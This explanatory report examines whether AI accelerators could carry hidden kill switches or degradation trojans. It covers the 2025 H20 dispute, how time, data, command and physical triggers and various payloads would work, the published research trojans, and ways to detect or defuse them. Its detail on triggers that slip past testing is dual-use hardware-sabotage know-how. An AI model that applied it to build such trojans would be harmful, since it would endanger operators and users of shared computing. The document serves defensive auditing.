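# Kill switches and hidden degradation in fleets of AI accelerators: judging the threat and telling it from ordinary failure

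## What a kill switch in an AI accelerator would be, and why people suspect one

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Examples include the graphics processors (GPUs) that NVIDIA and AMD sell to data centres and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs. A kill switch is a function, hidden or openly declared, that stops the chip from working. People fear that someone could build one into many chips before buyers receive them, leave it dormant for years, and then trigger it on a chosen date or with an outside signal. Milder versions would leave the chips running but slow them down or make some of their results wrong.

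Military buyers worried about kill switches in ordinary microprocessors long before today's AI industry existed. The worry spread to AI accelerators in the summer of 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over allegations that its chips could be shut down remotely.

### Where in a server hidden logic could sit

A company that trains or serves large AI models runs its accelerators as a fleet, often tens of thousands of near-identical chips, commonly installed eight to a server. The operator buys them in large batches, loads the same firmware on them and manages them with one set of tools, because anything else would cost far more. But a hidden change that came with the design or an update would then be present in every unit. Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure when many units fail together for the same reason.

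Firmware is software stored on a device that starts and manages its hardware. An accelerator's firmware sets its clock speed and power limit, among other things. The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board, also has its own firmware. An administrator can use the BMC from another building to switch the server off, read its temperatures and install updates, even while the main processors are down. Servers with a BMC therefore already have a remote off switch controlled by the owner, and the security question is whether anyone else can use it.

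| Layer | What sits there | Who has an opportunity to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Arithmetic units, clock circuits, memory controllers, security circuits | The designer, suppliers of licensed circuit blocks, the factory that makes the chip |
| Package | The chip and its stacks of fast memory, joined on a common base | The packaging plant, the memory maker |
| Board | Voltage regulators, sensors, small controller chips, the BMC | The board maker, parts suppliers, anyone who handles the board in transit |
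| Firmware | Start-up and control code for the accelerator, the BMC and other devices | The vendor, anyone who obtains the vendor's signing keys, an intruder who finds a flaw |
| Management software | Drivers, update services, monitoring tools | The vendor, the operator's own staff, an intruder on the network |

News coverage tends not to distinguish between these layers. A claim that "the chip" can be shut down remotely may refer to its circuitry, its firmware or a program on the server that houses it, and an auditor would have to look in a different place for each.

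### Triggers, payloads and what they do to a fleet

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, consisting of a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the condition that activates the dormant logic, such as a date, a count of operations, or a received signal. The payload is what the logic does once activated. Until the trigger condition occurs, the altered chip can behave just like an unaltered one, so a buyer who tests it on delivery may find nothing wrong. Malicious firmware also has a trigger and a payload, but it is not strictly a hardware trojan because it leaves the circuits unchanged.

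The bluntest payload disables the chip. If 2,500 servers stop within the same minute, the operator knows at once that something has happened, but will probably suspect a bad update or a power fault first. *Nowhere to Hide*, an article that divides attacks on chips into overt and covert methods, uses the kill switch as its main example of an overt one because the victim can see that the system is not working.

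Throttling, which means running a chip below its normal speed by lowering its clock, power or bandwidth, is much harder to notice than a shutdown. An operator whose 20,000 accelerators all run at 95 percent of normal speed loses the work of 1,000 chips, yet every chip still responds and every job still finishes. Accelerators also throttle themselves for good reasons, such as to avoid overheating, so a slow chip alone is not evidence of sabotage.

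Degradation is a lasting or gradual loss of speed, accuracy or working life. A payload might age the chips early, or corrupt a small share of their results without raising an error. Faulty chips also corrupt results this way with no attacker involved, which engineers call silent data corruption. Restoring the settings ends throttling, but wear on a chip is permanent, and a model trained with faulty arithmetic may stay damaged after the operator replaces the hardware.

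### Kill switches for AI models are a separate matter

In 2026, people also used the phrase "kill switch" for products and bills aimed at AI software. *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) described Sentry, an NVIDIA system that watches AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and quarantines any that cross their permitted boundaries. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit separate from the processor where the agent runs. It stops the agent and leaves the accelerators alone. An auditor would still want to inspect BlueField-4, because it is another computer in the server that can interrupt work.

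*Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reported in July on a bill that likewise concerns models, in this case those that cost $100 million or more to train. The US Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to throttle such a model or shut it down completely, with fines of up to $20 million a day. Throttling here means restricting the model, so a company could obey the order and run another program on the same chips a minute later.

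### From a Syrian radar to the H20

The popular history of the chip kill switch starts in September 2007, when Israeli jets bombed a suspected nuclear site in north-eastern Syria and a supposedly modern Syrian radar gave no warning. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008) recounts that military and technology bloggers soon guessed that somebody had built a backdoor (a hidden way past a device's normal controls) into the radar's commercial microprocessors and had used it by sending a code. The bloggers were speculating and produced no recovered chip as evidence.

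Sally Adee's article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum also reported a more specific claim, from an anonymous US defence contractor, that a "European chip maker" had recently built a remotely accessible kill switch into its microprocessors. The source said French defence contractors used the chips in military equipment and wanted a way to disable them if the equipment fell into hostile hands. The magazine could not independently confirm the account, which still rests on one unnamed person. It is plausible, though, because the switch was supposedly meant to protect exported weapons and the customer supposedly knew about it.

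The US Department of Defense took the general risk seriously enough to fund research. According to Newswise's *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, a press summary of Adee's article, the department's advanced-research arm had released details of a three-year programme called Trust in Integrated Circuits. Its aim was a reliable way to tell whether someone had compromised a chip, for use on systems such as the F-35 fighter. The programme is evidence that the Pentagon lacked such a method in 2008, but not that anyone had found a kill switch.

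Seventeen years later it was China that accused an American supplier. The H20 is an accelerator that NVIDIA developed for the Chinese market after the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in late 2023. The US government also banned H20 sales in April 2025, then reversed the ban in July. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned the public that makers of foreign chips, devices and software might have embedded backdoors that would let them control equipment by sending specific signals.

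Ten days later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA. In its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator wrote that US lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features in exported advanced chips, and that US AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. It told the company to explain the risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 and to submit supporting material.

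The regulator published nothing else to support its case. It did not name the experts, as heise's *Nvidia's response to China* pointed out, and its notice included no test results, chip examination or firmware analysis. The regulator said that serious security issues in NVIDIA's computing chips had recently come to light, but it identified no specific flaw. Its other claims were about what American politicians wanted and how mature NVIDIA's technology was, and neither shows what was in an H20 on sale in China.

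The suspicion had some basis in public statements from Washington. Earlier in 2025 Bill Foster, a congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips after sale was already built into NVIDIA's products. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* also reported that Foster was planning a bill with rules on tracking chips and preventing them from booting up. A Chinese official could have learned from that report that an American legislator wanted a form of kill switch, but not that one existed.

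NVIDIA answered on the day of the summons. A spokesperson said the company's chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). David Reber Jr., NVIDIA's chief security officer, followed with a longer reply in early August, which the company issued in Chinese on 6 August (Caixin, *CX Briefing*, 2025).

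Reber's post for NVIDIA, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denies that the company's GPUs have kill switches and argues that a hard-wired one creates a single point of failure, because anyone who discovers or steals the means of using it can use it against every owner at once, and no owner can remove it. Reber cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. He also rejects the comparison between a GPU kill switch and a phone's remote-wipe feature, which he says is not a hardware backdoor because the phone's owner chooses and controls it.

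The argument is a good reason for a vendor not to build a kill switch. The post is weaker as evidence that none exists, because it consists of the vendor's word. NVIDIA can also vouch only for what it knows. If a factory, a board maker or a single employee had secretly added something, the company could deny it in good faith.

Chinese state media were not satisfied. People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs", Reuters reported on 10 August in *Article says US firm's chip is 'neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced'* (2025). Yuyuan Tantian, another state-media outlet, went further than the regulator and alleged that NVIDIA chips could perform a "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Such proof is difficult for any vendor to provide, because an accelerator contains tens of billions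 of transistors, and showing that none of them does anything unwanted is a far larger task than showing that the chip works.

Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) cited people familiar with the matter who said that, in the weeks before 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent a range of firms notices discouraging use of the H20. The notices were strongest about government and national security work. The same regulator had similarly failed the American memory maker Micron in a 2023 security review, and operators of critical infrastructure had to drop its products. Beijing also had reasons to steer buyers toward Chinese chips whatever the H20 contained. According to heise's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*, Beijing was later reportedly considering an approval process in which companies would explain why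 domestic accelerators did not suffice. The pressure on buyers is therefore poor evidence that officials had found anything in the H20.

The regulator has published no technical finding since. The developments in the United States have been about tracking. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that can indicate which country a chip is in. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* described the location feature as an option that customers could install. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the tool at neoclouds (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. By a few days later, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking exported chips, to the annual defence bill, according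 to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

Software that reports a chip's location is not a kill switch, because it does not stop the chip. But Reber's distinction in 2025 depended on features being optional and under the user's control, and location reporting will no longer be optional for some customers. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Congressman Foster plans to go further, with a bill requiring advanced GPUs to have an operating licence that is verified before a chip can connect. A government that could withhold such a licence would have something close to a declared kill switch.

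### Who might want such a payload

States have the most obvious reasons to install a kill switch. It could keep exported equipment from being used against its maker, as in the French story. It could also let a state threaten a rival's computing in a crisis, or slow the rival's AI work without an open attack.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that saw a rival nearing a decisive lead in AI would regard that lead as a threat to its own survival and would sabotage the rival's project rather than wait. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The methods they describe escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with models, training data or chip factories while hackers quietly degrade training runs. The next steps are open cyberattacks on power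 and cooling, and then physical strikes on data centres.

This supports the motive better than the method. A payload in silicon takes years of preparation and access to someone else's supply chain, while bribing an employee or attacking a cooling plant takes neither. A hidden kill switch is also a poor deterrent, because a rival can fear it only after learning that it exists, and can then start searching for it and replacing the chips. A hidden payload makes more sense for a state that intends to use it, especially if the damage is slow and subtle, because operators expect some chips to fail and may not investigate further.

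A supplier might want a way to enforce export terms or disable stolen goods, but a secret switch would put its sales at risk. NVIDIA expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20 chips in China, and an allegation without technical evidence helped turn buyers away. A confirmed secret switch would presumably cost a supplier far more, and in every market, so suppliers have good reason to prefer controls they can declare.

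Insiders are harder to reason about, since one person may act for money, out of a grudge or under pressure from a foreign intelligence service. *Nowhere to Hide* quotes John Villasenor, an engineering professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who considers it a statistical certainty that somebody in the industry is both able and willing to sabotage a chip design and is well placed to do it. He is probably right, given how many people work on chips, but he is inferring this from their number, not from known cases. His remark also doesn't show how often such a person could get a change past colleagues and design checks.

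### Whether anyone has found one

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a kill switch in a shipped accelerator. The nearest documented case involves a different kind of chip and a different function. In 2012, researchers reported an undocumented way into a gate array, a chip whose logic the customer configures after buying it. Some commentators blamed China, but Errata Security (2012) disputed this. The researchers had found the access route by fuzzing, which means sending a port many unexpected inputs and watching for a response. Errata Security pointed out that people find backdoors in software the same way, without concluding that a foreign state put them there.

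The flaw was still serious, because it exposed customers' designs and defeated the encryption that kept outsiders from altering the chip's logic. The episode is useful to an auditor because it shows that outsiders can find a hidden function in a finished product without settling who put it there or why.

The lack of a confirmed case in accelerators is decent evidence that nobody has triggered a kill switch across a large fleet, because thousands of chips stopping together would be hard to keep secret. It is much weaker evidence that nobody is holding one in reserve. Anyone who had a switch would have good reason to save it, since its first use would prompt every other operator to look for one.

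## Judging whether a dormant trigger could work

A kill switch held in reserve needs a trigger that stays dormant through years of tests and ordinary work, then fires on demand. These requirements conflict because a condition rare enough to be unlikely to occur by accident is also hard to deliver on purpose, especially to a data centre with no outside network connection. Choosing a condition that is easier to deliver makes accidental firing more likely.

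### Elapsed time and amount of use

A time trigger is a counter. The chip's clock ticks at a known rate, the counter adds one at each tick, and the payload starts when the count reaches a set value or overflows, meaning that it runs out of digits and returns to zero. A counter with n binary digits (bits) overflows after 2^n ticks. At 1.5 GHz, a realistic speed for an accelerator, the clock ticks 1.5 billion times a second, which gives these waiting times:

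| Width of counter | Time to overflow at 1.5 GHz | Earliest test likely to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 2.9 seconds | Any power-on test |
| 40 bits | 12 minutes | A short bench test |
| 48 bits | 52 hours | A stress test over a long weekend |
| 56 bits | 556 days | None before the chip enters service |
| 64 bits | 390 years | None |

Going from three seconds to a year and a half takes 24 more bits, a trivial addition to an accelerator's circuitry.

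An air gap (the absence of any network link to the outside) doesn't protect against such a counter, because the counter needs no outside signal. Trippel, Shin and colleagues point out in *Bomberman* that whoever plants it needs no access to the chip after delivery and no knowledge of where the customer will use it. They also explain that the designer's own checks tend to miss it because the software simulations engineers run before manufacture typically cover only millions of cycles. At 1.5 GHz, three million cycles is two thousandths of a second of operation.

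Their tool, also called Bomberman, finds counters without running them to the end. It simulates the design and records the values each storage element takes. An element that repeats a value, or runs through every value it can hold without anything bad happening, cannot be a ticking counter, so the tool clears it and leaves the rest for engineers to inspect. The researchers planted six kinds of counter in four open-source designs, including counters that encrypted their count or spread it over several places. The tool found them all and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.2 percent of the harmless elements. But those designs are tiny compared with an accelerator, and the method needs the design's source code, so a fleet operator can't run such a check itself but can ask a vendor whether it does.

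Some triggers count use instead of time. In *TROJAN-GUARD*, Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025) built one that counts certain processor instructions, such as branches and jumps, and halts the processor once the count passes 100. Ordinary programs use these instructions so often that it would go off almost as soon as anyone tested the chip. It is useful for its intended purpose, training detection software, but a trigger meant to survive acceptance testing would need a far higher threshold, which the busiest chips would reach first.

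If every unit of a product contains the counter, so do the machines in the vendor's laboratory and those sold to the first customer. These machines would reach 556 days before most of the target fleet, and their failure would warn everyone else.

The simplest defence against a trigger that counts is to restart the chip, because a count held in ordinary circuitry disappears when the power goes off. The patent *System and methods for silencing hardware backdoors* proposes cutting power to the protected circuits for at least one clock cycle before they have run for longer than the period over which they were validated. A counter then never gets further than it did in testing, when nothing went wrong. Columbia Technology Ventures, Columbia University's licensing office, advertises the same idea in *Hardware Backdoor Disabled with Remote Power Resets and Simple Cryptography*. The defence fails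 if the chip saves the count in permanent memory, or if a software "reset" leaves part of the chip powered, so an operator would want to know what each kind of reset clears.

### Time-based failures that nobody intended

Nobody has published a case of a malicious timer in an accelerator, but engineers have accidentally shipped harmful timers several times. These accidents are the best available evidence of what an operator would see if a malicious one went off.

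In November 2019 a supplier told the server maker HPE that a firmware defect would make certain solid-state drives fail after 32,768 hours of powered-on time, or about 3.7 years. Three months later HPE learned of a second defect that would make other drives fail after 40,000 hours. The first figure is 2^15, one more than the largest number a signed 16-bit counter can hold, which strongly suggests an overflow. The second is round in decimal but not in binary, the sort of number a person might pick. HPE attributed both failures to firmware defects and issued updates, so a round decimal number is poor evidence of intent.

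The drives' timers started at first power-on. Storage arrays protect data by spreading it over several drives, on the assumption that the drives will not all fail in the same hour. But ServeTheHome, a site that covers server hardware, pointed out that drives that had always run together would reach 40,000 hours together, and the whole array would fail. NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, passed on a similar warning about the 32,768-hour defect and added that the data might be unreadable afterwards.

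A fault in AMD's second-generation EPYC server processors, code-named Rome, takes longer to appear. About 1,044 days after the last reset, a core that has entered a deep sleep state called CC6 fails to wake. AMD (2023) listed the fault publicly as erratum 1474 in April. ServeTheHome's *AMD EPYC 7002 Rome CPUs Hang After Less Than 3 Years* reproduced the erratum, in which AMD gives no cause and writes "No fix planned". The remedy is to disable the sleep state or restart in time. TechPowerUp's *Bug in AMD EPYC "Rome" Processors Puts Them to Sleep* (2023) reports that outsiders worked out a likely cause, which is that a signed 54-bit count of 10-nanosecond ticks overflows after 2^53 ticks, or 1,042.5 days. A reference clock running 0.14 percent slow would account for the remaining day and a half.

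Sabotage that behaved like this fault could be hard to recognise by its symptoms. Windows crashes with a particular error code, but Linux shows no obvious symptoms, and Dell's *PowerEdge* support article names uptime beyond 1,044 days as the main indicator. The uptime that software reports can also be too low, because the hardware may have been running before the software loaded. For this reason, Pau Monné (2023), in *[PATCH] amd*, wrote a workaround for Xen, software that runs several virtual machines on one server, that reads the processor's own time counter at start-up and disables the sleep state after 1,000 days. A shared piece of design had caused the same fault in several product lines. By December AMD had extended the erratum to two related generations of processor, as Pau Monné (2023), in *[PATCH v2] x86/amd*, noted when he widened the fix.

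Data-centre GPUs now have a confirmed case too. NVIDIA reports in its firmware notes for the DGX B300, a server with eight GPUs, that systems could hang after about 60 days or more of uptime. It traced the fault to the firmware that manages NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. That firmware has a counter that adds up the time spent processing messages. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists a fix for the same hang in the earlier B200 system. On its *Known issues* page, Google Cloud attributes B200 interruptions to two firmware faults and advises customers whose workloads stall to check for an uptime above 65 days or a specific error in the logs. If they find either, it advises them to reset the GPUs and to repeat the reset at least once every 60 days.

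A counter in accelerator firmware got through the vendor's testing, shipped in two product lines and hung working machines after about two months of uptime. This shows that a time trigger could enter a fleet unnoticed. The timing alone reveals little about motive, because a saboteur's counter could produce the same hang at the same uptime. The B200 fault looked innocent because the vendor identified the code responsible, explained it and removed it.

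Google's advice also helps against planted triggers that wait for a counter to overflow. At 1.5 GHz, a 53-bit counter takes 69 days to overflow, so on a GPU that gets a full reset every 60 days, no counter of that width or wider ever overflows.

### A pattern in the data

A data trigger compares the values passing through part of the chip with a stored pattern and fires when they match. It needs a comparison circuit in that part of the chip and someone who can send the pattern there.

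Functional tests are close to useless against it, because they would have to hit the pattern by chance. A tester who feeds random 64-bit values past the trigger, one per tick, for a week at 1.5 GHz would try about 10^15 of the 2^64 (1.8 × 10^19) possible values, so the chance of hitting the pattern is about 5 in 100,000. An auditor who began with a 1 percent suspicion that the chip contained such a trigger, and who finished the week without triggering it, should still have a suspicion of 0.99995 percent. Trying every pattern would take the same 390 years as the 64-bit counter.

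An attacker also has to avoid setting off the trigger by accident, which is more likely in a fleet because many chips run at once. If 20,000 accelerators each compared one random value per clock tick with a 64-bit pattern, a match would occur somewhere in the fleet about once a week, and a chip would fail for no apparent reason. A careful attacker would use a longer pattern, since 32 extra bits make an accidental match about four billion times rarer. These odds assume random data, but values in neural networks cluster around zero, so some patterns appear constantly and others almost never.

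A data trigger could reach an air-gapped AI data centre, because operators of isolated systems still bring in model files, training data and software from outside, and an attacker could hide a pattern in any of these. Trippel and colleagues argue that data triggers cannot reach air-gapped machines because the attacker has to interact with the chip after delivery, but that is too strong for this case. The practical difficulty is getting the pattern to the circuit intact. Software compresses text, splits it into numbered pieces, shuffles it and converts numbers to lower precision before the data reaches the arithmetic units, so the attacker must know that processing well. Model weights may arrive in a more predictable form, but an operator who converts them to another number format would break the pattern without knowing it was there.

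A pattern can also be a burst of activity. Yang, Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a trigger of this type in *A2* (2016). They added it to an open-source processor, had the chip fabricated on a 65-nanometre process and tested ten copies. The analogue trigger collects a little electric charge each time a chosen wire switches, and the charge steadily leaks away. Ordinary software switches that wire too rarely for the charge to build up. A program written to switch it rapidly set off the trigger after an average of 7 to 14 switches, depending on the trigger version and the switching speed, and the processor then gave that program operating-system privileges.

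The attack worked on all ten chips at six temperatures from −25 °C to 100 °C, and five ordinary benchmark programs did not set it off. It also left very little to find, since the added circuitry took up less than 0.08 percent of the chip's area and delayed the tapped wire by about 1.2 picoseconds, compared with a clock period of 4 nanoseconds. The analogue counter needed as little as one standard logic cell, compared with 91 for a digital counter with the same purpose. Once the switching stopped, the charge drained within microseconds, so an investigator who examined the trigger later would find it in its resting state.

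A2 is ten years old and was built into a small research processor, so it proves that such a trigger can work, but not how well it would work in a modern accelerator. *R2D2* (2018) presents a defence that monitors selected wires while the processor runs and raises an alarm when one switches abnormally often. The paper reports a test on a fabricated 130-nanometre chip containing an analogue trojan. The defence protects only the wires that its designers thought to monitor.

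To use A2, an attacker must be able to run a program. In a public cloud, they can do this for the price of renting the chip. In an isolated fleet, the program would have to arrive in software the operator chose to install or through an insider.

### A command through the host or the network

A command trigger fires when the chip receives a particular instruction from outside. An accelerator rarely communicates directly with the internet. Its instructions come from the driver on the host server, the BMC or another accelerator, so the attacker must control one of these or hide the command in traffic it passes on. In an isolated data centre, the remaining routes are an insider, a contractor's laptop on the management network, or an update that staff carry in.

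In *Evil from Within*, a paper from the 2024 ACSAC security conference, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues made a trojan of this kind for a machine-learning accelerator. An attack on a model's answers has to fit that model, but whoever alters an accelerator during design or manufacture does not know which models it will run years later. The researchers therefore left the trojan empty. It does nothing until someone loads it with a short list of replacement values after the chip has entered service. Even then, it stays dormant unless the accelerator runs the one model for which the attacker prepared the list. When that model runs, the trojan swaps in the replacements as the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) stream into the chip. The copy in the server's memory remains correct, so checking it does not reveal the swap.

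In the demonstration, a traffic-sign model classified stop signs as right-of-way signs when the image carried a particular visual mark. Changing only thirty parameters made the mark work 78 percent of the time, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 94 percent. The trojan's circuitry enlarged the accelerator design by 0.24 percent and added no clock cycles.

The team ran all this on a Xilinx gate array, reprogrammable hardware that they configured as an accelerator, and did not fabricate a chip. This matters most for the wake-up step. The researchers built no separate channel for loading the trojan; they reconfigured the gate array with the replacement values in place. An attacker could not do that with a fixed chip and would need a working command path through the driver or firmware that nobody noticed. Warnecke and colleagues argue that the attack would carry over to chips such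 as Google's TPU, whose architecture is similar. That is plausible for the parameter swapping, but the experiment is much weaker evidence on whether anyone could wake the trojan in a locked-down fleet. The researchers themselves count waking it as a second attack, on top of the one in the supply chain.

Updating the model can also defeat this trojan, which recognises its target by matching what the accelerator loads. A new version may no longer match. The researchers found that the replacement values still worked 79 to 92 percent of the time after further training changed the model, and they suggested loosening the match. A looser match would catch more versions, but presumably more unrelated models as well. An operator could also shuffle the order in which parameters reach the chip. This would stop the trojan from placing its replacements, but it wouldn't reveal that the trojan was there.

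The risk of accidental activation depends on how the designer protected the command. A long secret code is as hard to hit by chance as a long data pattern. A short or undocumented command is much easier to find by fuzzing, the method that exposed the hidden access route reported in 2012. Security teams also fuzz their own equipment and might trip a badly protected switch. Unlike a counter, a command has to reach the chip from outside, so it may leave a record in network captures, driver logs or the update history.

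### A physical condition

A trigger could respond to temperature, supply voltage or some other physical state. Accelerators already measure several of these to prevent damage, so the trigger might need no new sensor. Someone would have to change conditions inside the building to fire it deliberately, for instance by interfering with the cooling plant or the power supply. An air gap around the computers does not necessarily cover the building's control systems, which may have a separate outside connection for the maintenance contractor.

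The measurements in A2 show that this could work but would be unreliable. Charge leaks faster from a warm chip, so the trigger needed more switches at high temperatures, and Yang and colleagues noted that an attacker could tune it to fire only in the cold. But small manufacturing differences also affected whether the trigger fired. In one version, at a switching rate of 10.9 MHz, it never fired on two of the ten chips. Ten chips are too few to estimate a failure rate for a fleet, but an attacker who relied on a narrow physical threshold would have to expect the trigger to fail on some units and fire early on others.

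Accidental activation is the larger problem. Extreme temperatures are rare in service because data centres keep their temperature within a narrow range, but chip makers test parts hot and cold before sale. A trigger set outside the normal range could go off during those tests. A trigger set closer to that range could go off during the first cooling failure, when an operator would naturally blame the heat.

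A radio trigger, as in the Syrian story, requires an antenna and a receiver, and an accelerator has no ordinary reason to carry either. A location trigger is more realistic for equipment that moves, such as the Polish trains made by Newag. Investigators reported date and location locks in those trains' software. A chip in a rack has no satellite receiver and would have to infer its position from data supplied by the host.

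### Making a whole fleet fail at once

A trigger that works on one chip may still be useless for stopping a fleet at a chosen moment. Suppose an operator brings 2,500 servers into service over 90 days, every accelerator contains a counter that disables it after 556 days of uptime, and nobody restarts the servers. The first servers fail on day 556, and the rest follow over the next 90 days at about 28 a day. The failures are expensive, but the operator has time to notice that the failed servers all stopped at the same uptime and to restart the others, which resets their counters.

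In practice the failures would spread out further. Staff restart servers for updates and repairs, and each restart resets the count. Accelerators also change clock speed with load and temperature. A chip that averages 1.45 GHz instead of 1.5 GHz reaches the end of a 56-bit counter 19 days later.

Saving the count in permanent memory solves only part of this problem. HPE's drives kept their hour counts through every restart, so restarting them could not prevent the failure, and drives that entered service together still had matching counts. But a saved count measures each unit's age, so chips that started three months apart would fail three months apart.

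A trigger set for a shared date needs a clock that keeps calendar time. Servers have a battery-backed clock and usually correct it over a network. An accelerator normally gets the date from its host server, so a date trigger in its circuits depends on what the host reports. An auditor can test for such a trigger by taking a few machines out of service, setting their clocks forward by months or years and running normal work on them. A failure would be a strong lead. A clean result would rule out only the simplest date triggers, because the logic might also require a long uptime or check the date against a second source. Relying on the host's clock is also risky for the attacker, because one server with a wrongly set clock could reveal the payload early.

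An outside signal gives the attacker the best control over timing. A command sent over the management network could reach every server within seconds. A pattern in a model's weights would arrive wherever the operator loaded that model, which for a large service may mean thousands of accelerators in the same hour. But the attacker needs a way in at the time of the attack, which an air gap makes difficult. Against an isolated fleet, the attacker must either fix a date years in advance or rely on a pattern that arrives whenever the operator happens to import it.

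Operators can make a simultaneous failure less likely with little effort by restarting different racks on different days. If a fleet follows Google's 60-day advice this way, its racks never share the same count, and a counter that fires will disable one group of machines while the others are still running. Staggered restarts don't protect against a trigger set to a calendar date, so the clock test is still worth running.

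## Judging payloads that stop or slow a chip

A trigger does harm only if its payload can reach something the chip depends on. To stop or slow an accelerator, the payload must reach one of a few parts: the clock, the reset and power circuits, the unit that hands out work, the memory controllers, or the links to other chips. Which part it reaches largely determines whether a restart will fix the fault and what the operator notices first.

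### Hangs

The mildest way to stop a chip is a hang that does no damage and clears when the power is cut and restored. The payload must reach a control circuit that all work passes through, such as the unit that takes commands from the host server, and hold it in one state. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) lists this as a sample payload, in which the circuit enters a legitimate state and never leaves it. The operator first sees a job that has stopped making progress. In a training job, the first error message may come from a healthy chip that has waited too long for data from the stuck one.

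A recurring hang needs the same access and a trigger that can fire again. The denial-of-service example in *TROJAN-GUARD* is a trojan of this kind, placed in the design code of a small open-source processor core. It counts instructions of chosen kinds and, after a hundred or so, replaces the next instruction with one that halts the core. A reset clears both the count and the trigger, so the core runs normally until the trojan has counted another hundred or so and halts it again. Thorat and colleagues report neither a fabricated chip nor a simulated run of the payload, so their example shows how such a trojan could be written but little about how well it works.

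On an accelerator, the trigger would determine the time between hangs. A counter that overflows after 60 days would hang the chip 60 days after each reset, while a pattern in a model's weights would hang it again whenever staff reloaded that model. The first clue is often a repair history in which technicians restart the machine, find nothing wrong and return it to service, and then it stops again. Even if each chip hung only once every 60 days, at scattered times, a job using 1,024 chips would stop every 84 minutes on average.

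### Permanent disablement

To disable a chip for good, a payload must make a change that survives a loss of power. It could erase the stored firmware, blow the fuses in which a chip records permanent settings, or damage the circuits with too much voltage. A technician can sometimes rewrite erased firmware, but blown fuses or burnt circuits require a new part. After a restart, the accelerator is missing from the server's list of devices. If voltage did the damage, the BMC may also have logged an alarm.

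The published evidence for destructive payloads is thin. *Hardware Trojans in Power Conversion Circuits* (2023) proposes a trojan that interferes with a voltage converter so that the system either gets too much voltage or shuts down. The researchers modelled only the trigger, so they did not show the damage. *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) describes how a trojan in a gate array could turn an input pin into an output, causing a short circuit that destroys the device. This attack relies on the gate array's reprogrammable connections, whereas an accelerator's wiring is mostly fixed.

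### Throttling

An accelerator can already slow itself down, so a payload only needs to feed false input to the mechanism that does this. Elahi, Elshamy and colleagues (2024), in *MATTER*, point out that false temperature readings can make a chip cut its clock needlessly. The slowdown could be large, because the ordinary heat protection in their simulated four-core processor drops the clock from 4 GHz to 1 GHz above 80 °C. However, they did not test a needless slowdown. Their own attack hides real heat so that the protection fails to act, and they criticize earlier work on false sensor readings for never measuring how much speed the chip lost.

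| What the payload slows | What it must reach | What the operator is likely to see first |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | The clock control, or a temperature reading it relies on | A low clock speed, perhaps with a high reported temperature |
| Power | The power limit or the voltage regulator | Lower power draw than neighbouring chips doing the same work |
| Memory | A memory controller or the memory itself | A normal clock, but slow progress on work that moves much data |
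| Links | A link controller or the network inside the chip | Long waits whenever chips exchange results |

Restoring the right setting or resetting the chip ends the slowdown if the payload changed only a setting. If altered circuitry keeps supplying the false input, a reset helps only until the trigger fires again, and the lasting fix is to replace the chip. Some payloads are also easier to detect than others. *TrappeD* (2020) proposes trojans in memory chips that make reads and writes fail, but a data-centre accelerator checks its memory for errors and counts them, so this payload would probably show up in the telemetry. *Network-on-Chip Firewall* (LeMay and Gunter, 2018) mentions that a malicious circuit block could flood a chip's internal network with requests and crowd out the other blocks. The chip's clock and temperature would still look normal during such a flood.

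The clearest figures for a slowdown come from *Security Analysis of Tunnel Field-Effect Transistor for Low Power Hardware* (2017). Its trojan disrupts branch prediction, a processor's guesses about which instructions it will need next. The processor core completed 20 to 58 percent fewer instructions per clock cycle, depending on which of six benchmark programs it ran. In the version with conventional transistors, the trojan changed the core's average power consumption by 21 percent, which an engineer with a clean copy for comparison could hardly miss. GPUs make little use of branch prediction, so this payload would not carry over to them, but the slowdown from other payloads would probably also vary widely between programs. An operator who suspects throttling therefore has to compare chips on the same work.

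### What the Trust-Hub examples are worth

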